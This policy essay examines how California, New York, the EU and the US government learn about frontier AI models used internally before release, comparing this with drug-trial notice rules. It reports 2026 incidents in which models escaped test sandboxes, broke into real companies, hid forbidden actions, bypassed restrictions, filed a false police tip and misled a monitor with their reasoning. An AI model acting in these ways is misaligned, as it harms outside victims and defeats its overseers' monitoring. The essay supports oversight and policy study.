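The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, the law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but it does require the company to follow its own framework. A company that promises a week of tests before wide internal use must run them, but it can drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days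 of the change.

SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply the company builds it into other systems or how far it relies on the results. If 200 engineers write code with a new model for two weeks, one company might call that extensive use and another might call it testing. A better definition would clarify when the company must do its own review, but it wouldn't give the state any warning, because SB 53 doesn't require the company to tell anyone that the review has happened.

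A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow "another reasonable schedule". The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know.

These summaries are the only routine reports on internal use that California gets. The office receives the company's account of its assessments without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find nothing in the law that would let it check that account independently. The summaries can also become outdated between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable,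 but if each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company has nothing further to disclose until the next summary.

Incident reports are due sooner. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

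But SB 53 would require developers to report few internal incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the state would probably already know about it. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Suppose an internal model breaks out of its test environment and copies files from another company's server. If nobody is hurt and the model hasn't deceived its developer, SB 53 probably doesn't require a report. Legislators chose this narrow scope. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists, among their changes, limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

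Employees could also reveal a problem that a developer glossed over in its summary, but only if they recognise it and are willing to take the risk of reporting it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

There is a serious case for rules this light. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for anyone to know which detailed rules would work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write specific tests into law, but a weaker reason to let months pass before the state hears about a model, since a company can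 give notice even if no one agrees on how to test for danger.

The "verify" half of the approach is less developed. California recently passed two laws to strengthen it, one creating a framework for organisations that assess AI models and the other a state register of AI auditors. In November 2026 the state announced recommendations to go further and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these are not law.

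### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments its text is almost identical to SB 53, down to the undefined "extensively" and the quarterly summaries of internal risk. Kwon and Casper identify a few differences:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
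- A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years.
- The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.
- It has no whistleblower protections of its own.

The disclosure statement is the closest these state rules come to advance notice, because a company must file it before starting. It is useful because a regulator can't ask a company about its internal models without knowing that the company has any. But it identifies the developer rather than the model, so a company that registers in 2027 could start using several new models before its renewal in 2029 without filing another.

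Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. AEI groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU dispute over internal models

The AI Act treats models and systems differently. A model is what training produces, and a system is that model plus the software, connections and permissions that let it do something. The Act applies to companies that place either on the EU market, and also to companies that put a system "into service".

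Placing something on the market means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the company charges for it. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, and the definition includes supply "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff an internal coding system therefore seems to be putting that system into service.

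The Act's duties to assess and report systemic risk apply to models. Its scope provision covers companies that put systems into service, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market. On a plain reading, a model is therefore outside the Act until the company places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

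Pistillo considers two ways around this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include supplying a model to your own business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support by listing a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo doubts that it fits the words' natural meaning, and it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

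Pistillo finds an argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose.) According to Recital 97, if a company integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". To write code or run experiments, a model needs access to files, tools and computers, and once a company provides these, the model is part of a system. When staff begin to use that system, the company has put it into service, so the model counts as being on the market even though it has no customers.

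Recital 97 also offers some support for the other side. It says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model only for in-house work that isn't essential to what it offers outsiders and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices would probably qualify, but one that writes the training code for the company's next product is a harder case. The company could argue that it would have built the product without the model, only more slowly. A regulator could reply that a model is essential if the company relies on it for most of its code. The company's argument gets weaker as developers automate more of their research.

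A separate exemption covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it is meant for cases such as models built with deliberate flaws so that safety researchers can study them. They don't think it covers a model that speeds up the development of commercial products, even though its users are researchers.

Location also matters, because most leading developers are American. If only staff in San Francisco use a model, the company may not have "put into service" anything in the Union. Pistillo says it is unclear how regulators will interpret that phrase. The Act also applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output, which could happen if an American lab shares results from an internal research system with its staff there. But that provision mentions systems, not models, so it doesn't settle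 which duties would follow.

Interest in the question grew after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, and warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. Pistillo favours coverage in many cases but calls the question open. The reading based on Recital 97 looks better for a model that helps build commercial products. But although a recital can guide how a court interprets a law, it can't create a duty by itself, so it would be an uncomfortable basis for fining a company.

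### What the EU would receive

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report when they place a model on the market. The report covers test results and security measures, and must describe how the company has used the model so far, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and whether it will use other AI models to do so.

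If the Recital 97 argument is right, this report would be due when the company first puts the model to use internally. The EU would then have something close to notice at first real use, in far more detail than California's summaries but without a waiting period. If the argument is wrong, the AI Office would get the report only at release and would learn about the internal use after it had happened. It would get no report on a model that the company never releases. Its main document on such a model would be the company's Safety and Security Framework, which Kwon and Casper describe as a high-level account of the company's processes.

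The Code does require signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Kwon and Casper read this reporting duty as applying even to a model that is never released.

The Commission has had enforcement tools for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Uuk argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* that the real test of the law begins when the Commission has to use them. A Commission decision about an internal model would do more to settle the dispute than further commentary.

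### Partner access

Under California's SB 53, giving an unreleased model to even one outside company to use normally counts as deploying it, because the law doesn't require a public launch or a minimum number of users. The developer must publish its transparency report on the model by the time that company gets access. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners for cyber defence would count as deployment, since the partners used the model to protect real software.

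SB 53 makes an exception when a developer gives outsiders the model for the "primary purpose" of having them help develop or evaluate it. Giving a safety organisation a model to test for a month, or a contractor a model to help train, therefore doesn't trigger the report. The exception is sensible because a developer would otherwise have to publish its safety findings before outside testers could contribute to them.

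The law also leaves room for argument because it depends on the "primary" purpose of the access but doesn't say how to identify it. Suppose a bank gets early access so that it can look for flaws in its own systems and tell the developer how well the model performs. The bank is both using the model and evaluating it, and the developer makes the first judgement about which purpose is primary. If the developer calls the arrangement an evaluation, it publishes nothing and the state may never hear of the bank's access. That label becomes harder to defend as more outsiders get access and do more real work with the model.

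The AI Act's definition of placing on the market would seem to cover supplying a model to even a single European partner, including for free. If every partner is outside the EU, the developer could argue that it hasn't yet placed the model on the EU market. A developer could therefore have to publish a report under California law without having to send anything to EU regulators about the same early-access programme.

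The federal government's voluntary scheme, which includes an optional 30 days of government access, also centres on partner access. Under the June 2026 executive order in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cybersecurity abilities rather than on computing power. Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies and, if it does, work with the government to choose the partners.

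The order's 30 days are counted back from partner access, whereas the FDA's are counted back from first human use. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced partner access on 7 April. If the order had existed then and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have gained access on 8 March, 12 days after internal use began. A rule based on first internal use would have required a filing by 25 January, 30 days before that use began.

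The government could test the model directly, whereas FDA reviewers mostly read the sponsor's data. Under SB 53 this access would presumably count as evaluation, so a developer could offer it without having to publish anything. But the order doesn't call for developers to disclose what their own staff are doing with the model in the meantime.

### Public release

SB 53 requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with", the deployment of a new frontier model, so a developer can wait to publish the report until customers get access. All frontier developers must give basic facts, including the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and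 details that would endanger security, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why.

The listed items don't include how long employees had the model or what they used it for. A developer might mention its internal review among the other steps it took to follow its framework, but it can meet the requirement without giving any dates. The EU's Model Report is more useful on this point because it directly covers past use.

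In California, a developer whose partners already have a model may not need to publish a second report when it releases that model to the public. The reporting duty applies to new models and to "substantially modified" versions of existing ones, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial.

The federal government has intervened in model releases much more forcefully than the June order suggests. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which cut off public access to them, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that access returned on 1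 July. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. OpenAI's statement supports the claim that the government asked for a delay. The think tank also infers, plausibly, that the company agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Even if the critics are right about licensing, the steps as they describe them all concerned which outsiders could use a model. An American developer can apparently need the government's agreement to sell a model without having to disclose that it has been using the model internally for months.

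Outsiders can't check whether the voluntary scheme mentions internal use. The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it still hadn't published the document. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to obtain the framework, the government's legal basis for it and the names of the participating companies. By contrast, the FDA keeps individual INDs secret but publishes the rules for filing them.

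### What companies publish voluntarily

Most of what the public knows about internal deployment comes from the AI companies themselves. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, where appropriate, before and during its training, but they didn't promise to publish each assessment before staff used the model.

System cards often mention internal use in passing. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the company gave staff several versions during late-stage training and that more people used them over time. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a version that wasn't yet final. Charnock and colleagues collect other examples. OpenAI has said its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Anthropic has said its staff became about four times as productive, on average,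 with Mythos Preview. Such remarks show that developers use unreleased models for important work, but they usually appear at or after release and rarely say exactly when that use began.

Beyond system cards, Anthropic has published separate reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed one of these reports using internal documents and the company's answers to its questions. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Such access can reveal problems that a summary sent to a state office would not, but the company decides whether to grant it.

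METR's report comparing companies in February and March 2026, which Pistillo cites, found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A two-month lead could begin and end between two of California's quarterly summaries.

Companies also differ in when outside safety tests finish. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, one of five developers said these tests finished only after broad internal deployment, and another said they finished before it. A company that waits for the results can act on them before its staff depend on the model.

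Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers also disclose how long internal models typically run without human direction, how many employees have access, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also want benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Developers have reason to hesitate, because competitors could infer from a sudden shift of computing power to internal work that a new model exists, and might speed up their own research in response. Charnock and colleagues favour confidential reports, which would avoid most of this risk, though they concede that a company may still dislike a regulator's conclusions.

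### Who learns what, and when

This table assumes a large developer. New York's rules will largely match California's from January 2027, apart from the differences above.

| Stage | California | European Union | Federal government | Public, if the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff testing | Nothing about the model; the company's framework is already public | Notice within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the computing threshold, if the Act covers it | Nothing required | Usually nothing yet |
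| Internal deployment | Confidential risk summaries, by default every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Disputed: a Model Report when internal use begins, or only the company's general framework | Nothing required | Occasional risk reports and outside reviews |
| Partner access | Public transparency report by the first day, unless partners mainly develop or evaluate the model | Model Report once a partner in the EU gets the model | Optional access to the model for up to 30 days beforehand | Sometimes a fuller system card |
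| Public release | Public transparency report by release day, if not already published | Model Report by EU release, if not already sent | No published requirement, though the government has asked for a delay | Usually a system card, sometimes with a history of internal use |

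## What risks have appeared before public release?

In 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of at least four outside organisations while Anthropic and OpenAI were testing them. An outsider could also steal an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or the company could use it to speed up its own research so much that nobody else has time to prepare. Keeping a model inside the company increases some of these dangers compared with releasing it, and reduces others.

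### Models that act against instructions

Employees can often do more with a model than customers can. Developers switch off the filters that block dangerous requests so they can measure what the model can do, and they may connect it to the company's code, computers and training runs. Stix and colleagues worry most about a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If a company used such a model to automate its research, the model could gain control of more and more resources before anyone noticed.

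Before release, a developer can also keep the model off the internet, record everything it does and shut it down at once. It partly loses these precautions once customers have the model. In the incidents of 2026, the barriers to the internet failed, and in Anthropic's case nobody read the records for months.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, one of them for internal research only, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the review on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

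All three happened during security exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the exercises.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site where programmers download code. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose systems the model then entered. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

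In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Some incidents that people discuss alongside these involved models already on sale, so they aren't all evidence about the period before release.

| Incident | Could outsiders use the model yet? | When it happened | When it came to light |
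|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August |
| Break-in by Anthropic's internal research model | No, and Anthropic planned no general release | Between April and July | Anthropic found it on 24 July |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by several OpenAI models | Not the internal research model | By July | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |
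| Break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 | Probably not, since Anthropic runs these tests before release | Between April and July | Anthropic found them on 24 July |
| Unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | Vetted partners could from June | By early August | The testers reported it on 4 August |
| False police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes, since October 2025 | 18 July | Anthropic found it more than two months later |

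The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the others for about three. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone watching the logs to step in. The first two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents starts at discovery, so it would not have shortened these delays.

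Anthropic also had to revise its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning failures to make a model behave as its developer intends, because the models had described their targets as simulated. By September Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, so a regulator reading those audits probably wouldn't have expected it either.

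Anthropic found that the security filters on the public Claude Fable 5, which were missing in these tests, would have blocked the three main incidents. But the tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, which customers routinely let models use. Testing a model without filters can therefore be safer than selling it with them, as long as the model being tested can't reach the internet.

The British test was different because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring Mythos 5's hacking ability with the model's filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. So a capable outside tester can create much the same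 danger as a developer.

Smaller incidents have also come from everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around limits on what it could access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

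On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic didn't find out for more than two months, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), though the tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026).

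Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for about nine months by then, and a customer could have given it the same task. A company that had to file a notice before first using the model internally would have filed it in 2025, long before anyone thought of this task. The incident is better evidence for monitoring internal use continuously than for requiring disclosure earlier.

Anthropic tightened its controls after the summer. It paused some training and moved staff to security work, and those teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old roles, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's action if the model seems to be trying to escape a test, then alerts a person. In October, Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal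 evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

### Theft of an unreleased model

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't switch it off. A model is probably harder to steal before public release, because release tends to put copies in more data centres and make more criminals and foreign governments aware that there is something worth stealing. Release doesn't usually give customers the weights, because they send their requests to a model that stays on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, are the exception.

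A theft before release could do more damage than a later one, because nobody outside the company would have begun to prepare. If someone had stolen Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, they could have used it to find unknown flaws in major operating systems before Anthropic's partners began using it to fix them. Security therefore needs to be in place as soon as a dangerous model exists. Anthropic announced stricter protection against theft when it launched Claude Opus 4, although the weights must have existed earlier. It may have put much of that protection in place before the launch.

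Models broke into a security company in Anthropic's July report and, in OpenAI's case, a company that stores other people's AI models. The break-ins Anthropic reported didn't involve theft of a model. The company says that no model copied itself out and that the tests ran on computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems. But an attacker could use a similar model to try to steal a developer's weights, so the threat of theft probably grows as models improve, whether or not developers release them.

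### Misuse by employees

An employee who wants to cause harm may have access to a model without filters and know which activities the company monitors. But employees are far fewer than customers, and the company has chosen them, knows their names and can log what they do.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in 100,000 would use a powerful model for a serious crime. A company with 5,000 employees would have, on average, 0.05 such people on its staff, while a service with 50 million users would have 500. If each employee and each customer could do the same damage, the filters on the public version would have to stop 99.99 percent of these customers' attempts to bring the risk down to the internal level.

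An employee can pose a greater risk than an ordinary user, because someone who can change the training of the next model could affect everyone who later uses it. Stix and colleagues also consider a different insider risk, that a company that has automated its research could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions without outsiders noticing. Vetting staff offers little protection against this if the company's leaders are the ones misusing the model.

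There is little public evidence about insiders misusing a model before release. In Anthropic's four break-ins, nobody had asked the model to attack a real target. The concern about insiders rests on what they could do with their access, and for ordinary crime there is less reason to worry about them than about customers.

### Faster research that outsiders can't see

Faster AI research could speed up work on safety, but it could also let a company build much more capable models before governments and other companies are ready for them. The company can do this without selling anything, so the risk comes mainly from internal use. Releasing a model could reduce the risk by letting outsiders see how far the company has got.

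The public version may also be less useful for such research. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it weakened the model's help with some AI development work without telling users when it did so. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Customers testing the released model would therefore have had a poor idea of how much it could help the company's own researchers.

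METR published an unusually detailed outside study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models on 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company, interviewing about 15 employees and looking at internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

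The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores had understated its models' abilities. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

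In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was more confident that growth in computing power couldn't explain it. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

If METR's central estimate is right, the three months between two of California's risk summaries now bring about as much progress as six months did at the old pace. The equivalent would be about four months if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and nine months if it were 3 times as fast.

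There is fairly good evidence of acceleration at one company, but outsiders can see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing the details could speed up the research people are worried about, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's conclusion.

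Anthropic's risk report gives a smaller example of the same problem. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it omitted how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain it was.

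### Claude Mythos, from first use to wider release

The Claude Mythos models show how long outsiders can go without information about an important model. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so the last stages in this sequence concern Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | Training showed signs of unusual ability, and Anthropic held its 24-hour review | Anthropic had announced nothing |
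| 24 February | Staff got an early version of Mythos Preview | Anthropic had still announced nothing |
| Late February to early April | Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws | At most, leaked hints of a new and larger class of model |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced access for selected partners | The system card gave the date of first internal use, test results and examples of misbehaviour |
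| Early June | Vetted partners got Mythos 5 and the public got Fable 5 | Anyone could try Fable 5 and read a new system card |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the break-in by Mythos 5 | The public learned of it about seven weeks after the launch |

The system card for Mythos Preview openly described what had gone wrong. In one safety test, researchers told the model to try to escape from a closed environment. It succeeded, then published details of what it had done on several obscure public websites without being asked, according to Futurism. In rare cases it also tried to hide actions that it appeared to know were forbidden. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that Anthropic attributed these behaviours to earlier versions with fewer safeguards. Those versions existed only inside the company, so they exposed only its staff, its systems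 and whatever the model could reach from there.

The card also gave rates from Anthropic's automated monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, reports that the model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002 percent. These rates are low, but a company whose staff and automated systems generate ten million responses could still see up to 1,000 cases of the first kind and 20 of the second. The count also depends on what the monitors catch. Some new monitors that Anthropic later tested on the Mythos 5 break-in missed it because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

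People outside Anthropic had no official account of the model for 42 days, and they know when internal use began only because Anthropic chose to disclose the date.

The June launch is more troubling. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the break-in by Mythos 5 as part of pre-deployment testing. If so, the model had already attacked real companies when partners received it, and neither the partners nor Anthropic knew. The launch documents couldn't have mentioned the incident because Anthropic hadn't yet looked for it.

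### The case that release is riskier

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview also supports the opposite view. It let its own staff use the model for six weeks but wouldn't sell it to the public, presumably because it thought the model was more dangerous in strangers' hands than in employees'. That is surely right for cybercrime. Release gives a model to unvetted people, some of whom will spend months trying to defeat its filters. It also exposes far more people to any mistakes the model makes.

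Developers also rate the current danger from internal use as low. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage from its models, in both internal and external use, was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The assessment deliberately excluded harm that people intend, so it doesn't cover theft or misuse by employees.

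METR has partly supported the more recent ratings. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous report, finding that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the company's reliance on a small staff survey.

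The known damage from the 2026 incidents was modest too. The models stole credentials and data and deleted some records, but no developer has linked these incidents to a death, and criminals regularly do worse with ordinary tools. The incidents still show that unreleased models can harm people outside the company, so important things can happen before release. They don't show that internal use is more dangerous overall than release.

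The argument that release is the riskier moment is also weaker for a model's own misbehaviour than for misuse by people. Anthropic says it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do, so the people running the tests use the model when the least is known about it. Customers get a version that has been tested and has filters. The risk from research acceleration may begin months before release, because the model may already be speeding up the company's work.

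In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before developers deploy them, "both internally and externally". In their letter (ARI, 2026), the groups accuse AI companies of not being fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The dates in Anthropic's reports suggest a problem with detection rather than disclosure. Anthropic told the victims of the first three break-ins, or began trying to, within three days of finding them, and told the public within six. But the evidence had been in its files for up to three months before it found the break-ins, and it started looking only after a competitor disclosed an incident of its own.

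## Where does the comparison with drugs hold, and where does it fail?

The case for borrowing from drug law rests on three premises:

1. A product can hurt people as soon as they come into contact with it, whether or not anyone has sold it.
2. The first contact happens when people know least about the product.
3. The developer knows more about the product than anyone outside the company.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that a developer should notify a regulator before the first exposure. Kwon and Casper rely on much the same premises when they contrast AI rules with drug trials, though they don't lay them out like this. The argument also needs a fourth premise, that the regulator can do something useful with the notice. The FDA has expert reviewers, accepted tests and the power to impose a clinical hold, but an AI regulator might have none of these.

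### Do the premises hold for AI?

Like a drug, an AI model can cause harm before it is sold. People are exposed to a drug by taking it. The closest equivalent for an AI model is contact with whatever the model can reach, such as files, computers and other people's systems. Inside the company, that can include private code and training runs, and the break-ins of 2026 showed that an unreleased model can also reach people outside the company.

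An unreleased AI model can be dangerous even before employees use it, because it is worth stealing. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a conference paper that builds on Carpenter's earlier essay, contrasts this with a failed drug, which sits on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize it and use it.

People seem to know least about a model when staff first use it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that nearly all the severe incidents with that model involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic had checked the first of these versions for only 24 hours, whereas a drug sponsor typically spends 12 to 18 months on animal studies. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the system card, staff ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. They tested whether the model would try to smuggle out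 its own weights, looked for signs that it was hiding dangerous abilities, and replayed a week of real coding requests from employees.

With AI, this early ignorance can also return. A drug stays the same molecule while researchers learn about it, but when a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools, some of the developer's earlier findings no longer apply.

The developer clearly knows more than outsiders do. Charnock and colleagues list many things that only the developer can disclose, such as how much of its computing power goes to internal models, which uses it forbids, and whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors. The government has narrowed the gap a little. By May 2026, federal testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Fortune, 2026).

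But a developer can know too little about its own system, even if it knows more than anyone else. Anthropic went months without noticing break-ins recorded in its own files, so a notice from the company would not have mentioned them. The IND partly solves this problem by making sponsors learn more before they file, since they must submit animal data. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the same effect across the whole drug industry. It cites an argument by Amy Kapczynski, one of its advisers, that people understood little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

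### What approval needs and what notice needs

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that frontier AI doesn't yet meet several of the conditions under which approval regulation can work, though they stress that this could change. They think the biggest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development, and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk.

A notice rule modelled on the IND needs less. The last column below applies their conditions to notice, which they don't discuss separately.

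| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI | Does notice need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined thing to regulate | A molecule | A model that changes with retraining and new tools | Yes |
| Known companies | Patents, high costs and filings identify them | The largest developers are well known, but smaller firms can modify models | Yes |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms with established statistics | Unsettled tests and harms that nobody has thought of | Only to decide whether to stop something |
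| A way to see whether companies test | INDs, hospitals and research funders | Mostly the developer's word | Not for the notice itself |
| A way to catch unreported activity | Insurers, doctors and law enforcement | Providers of computing power might notice large training runs | Yes |

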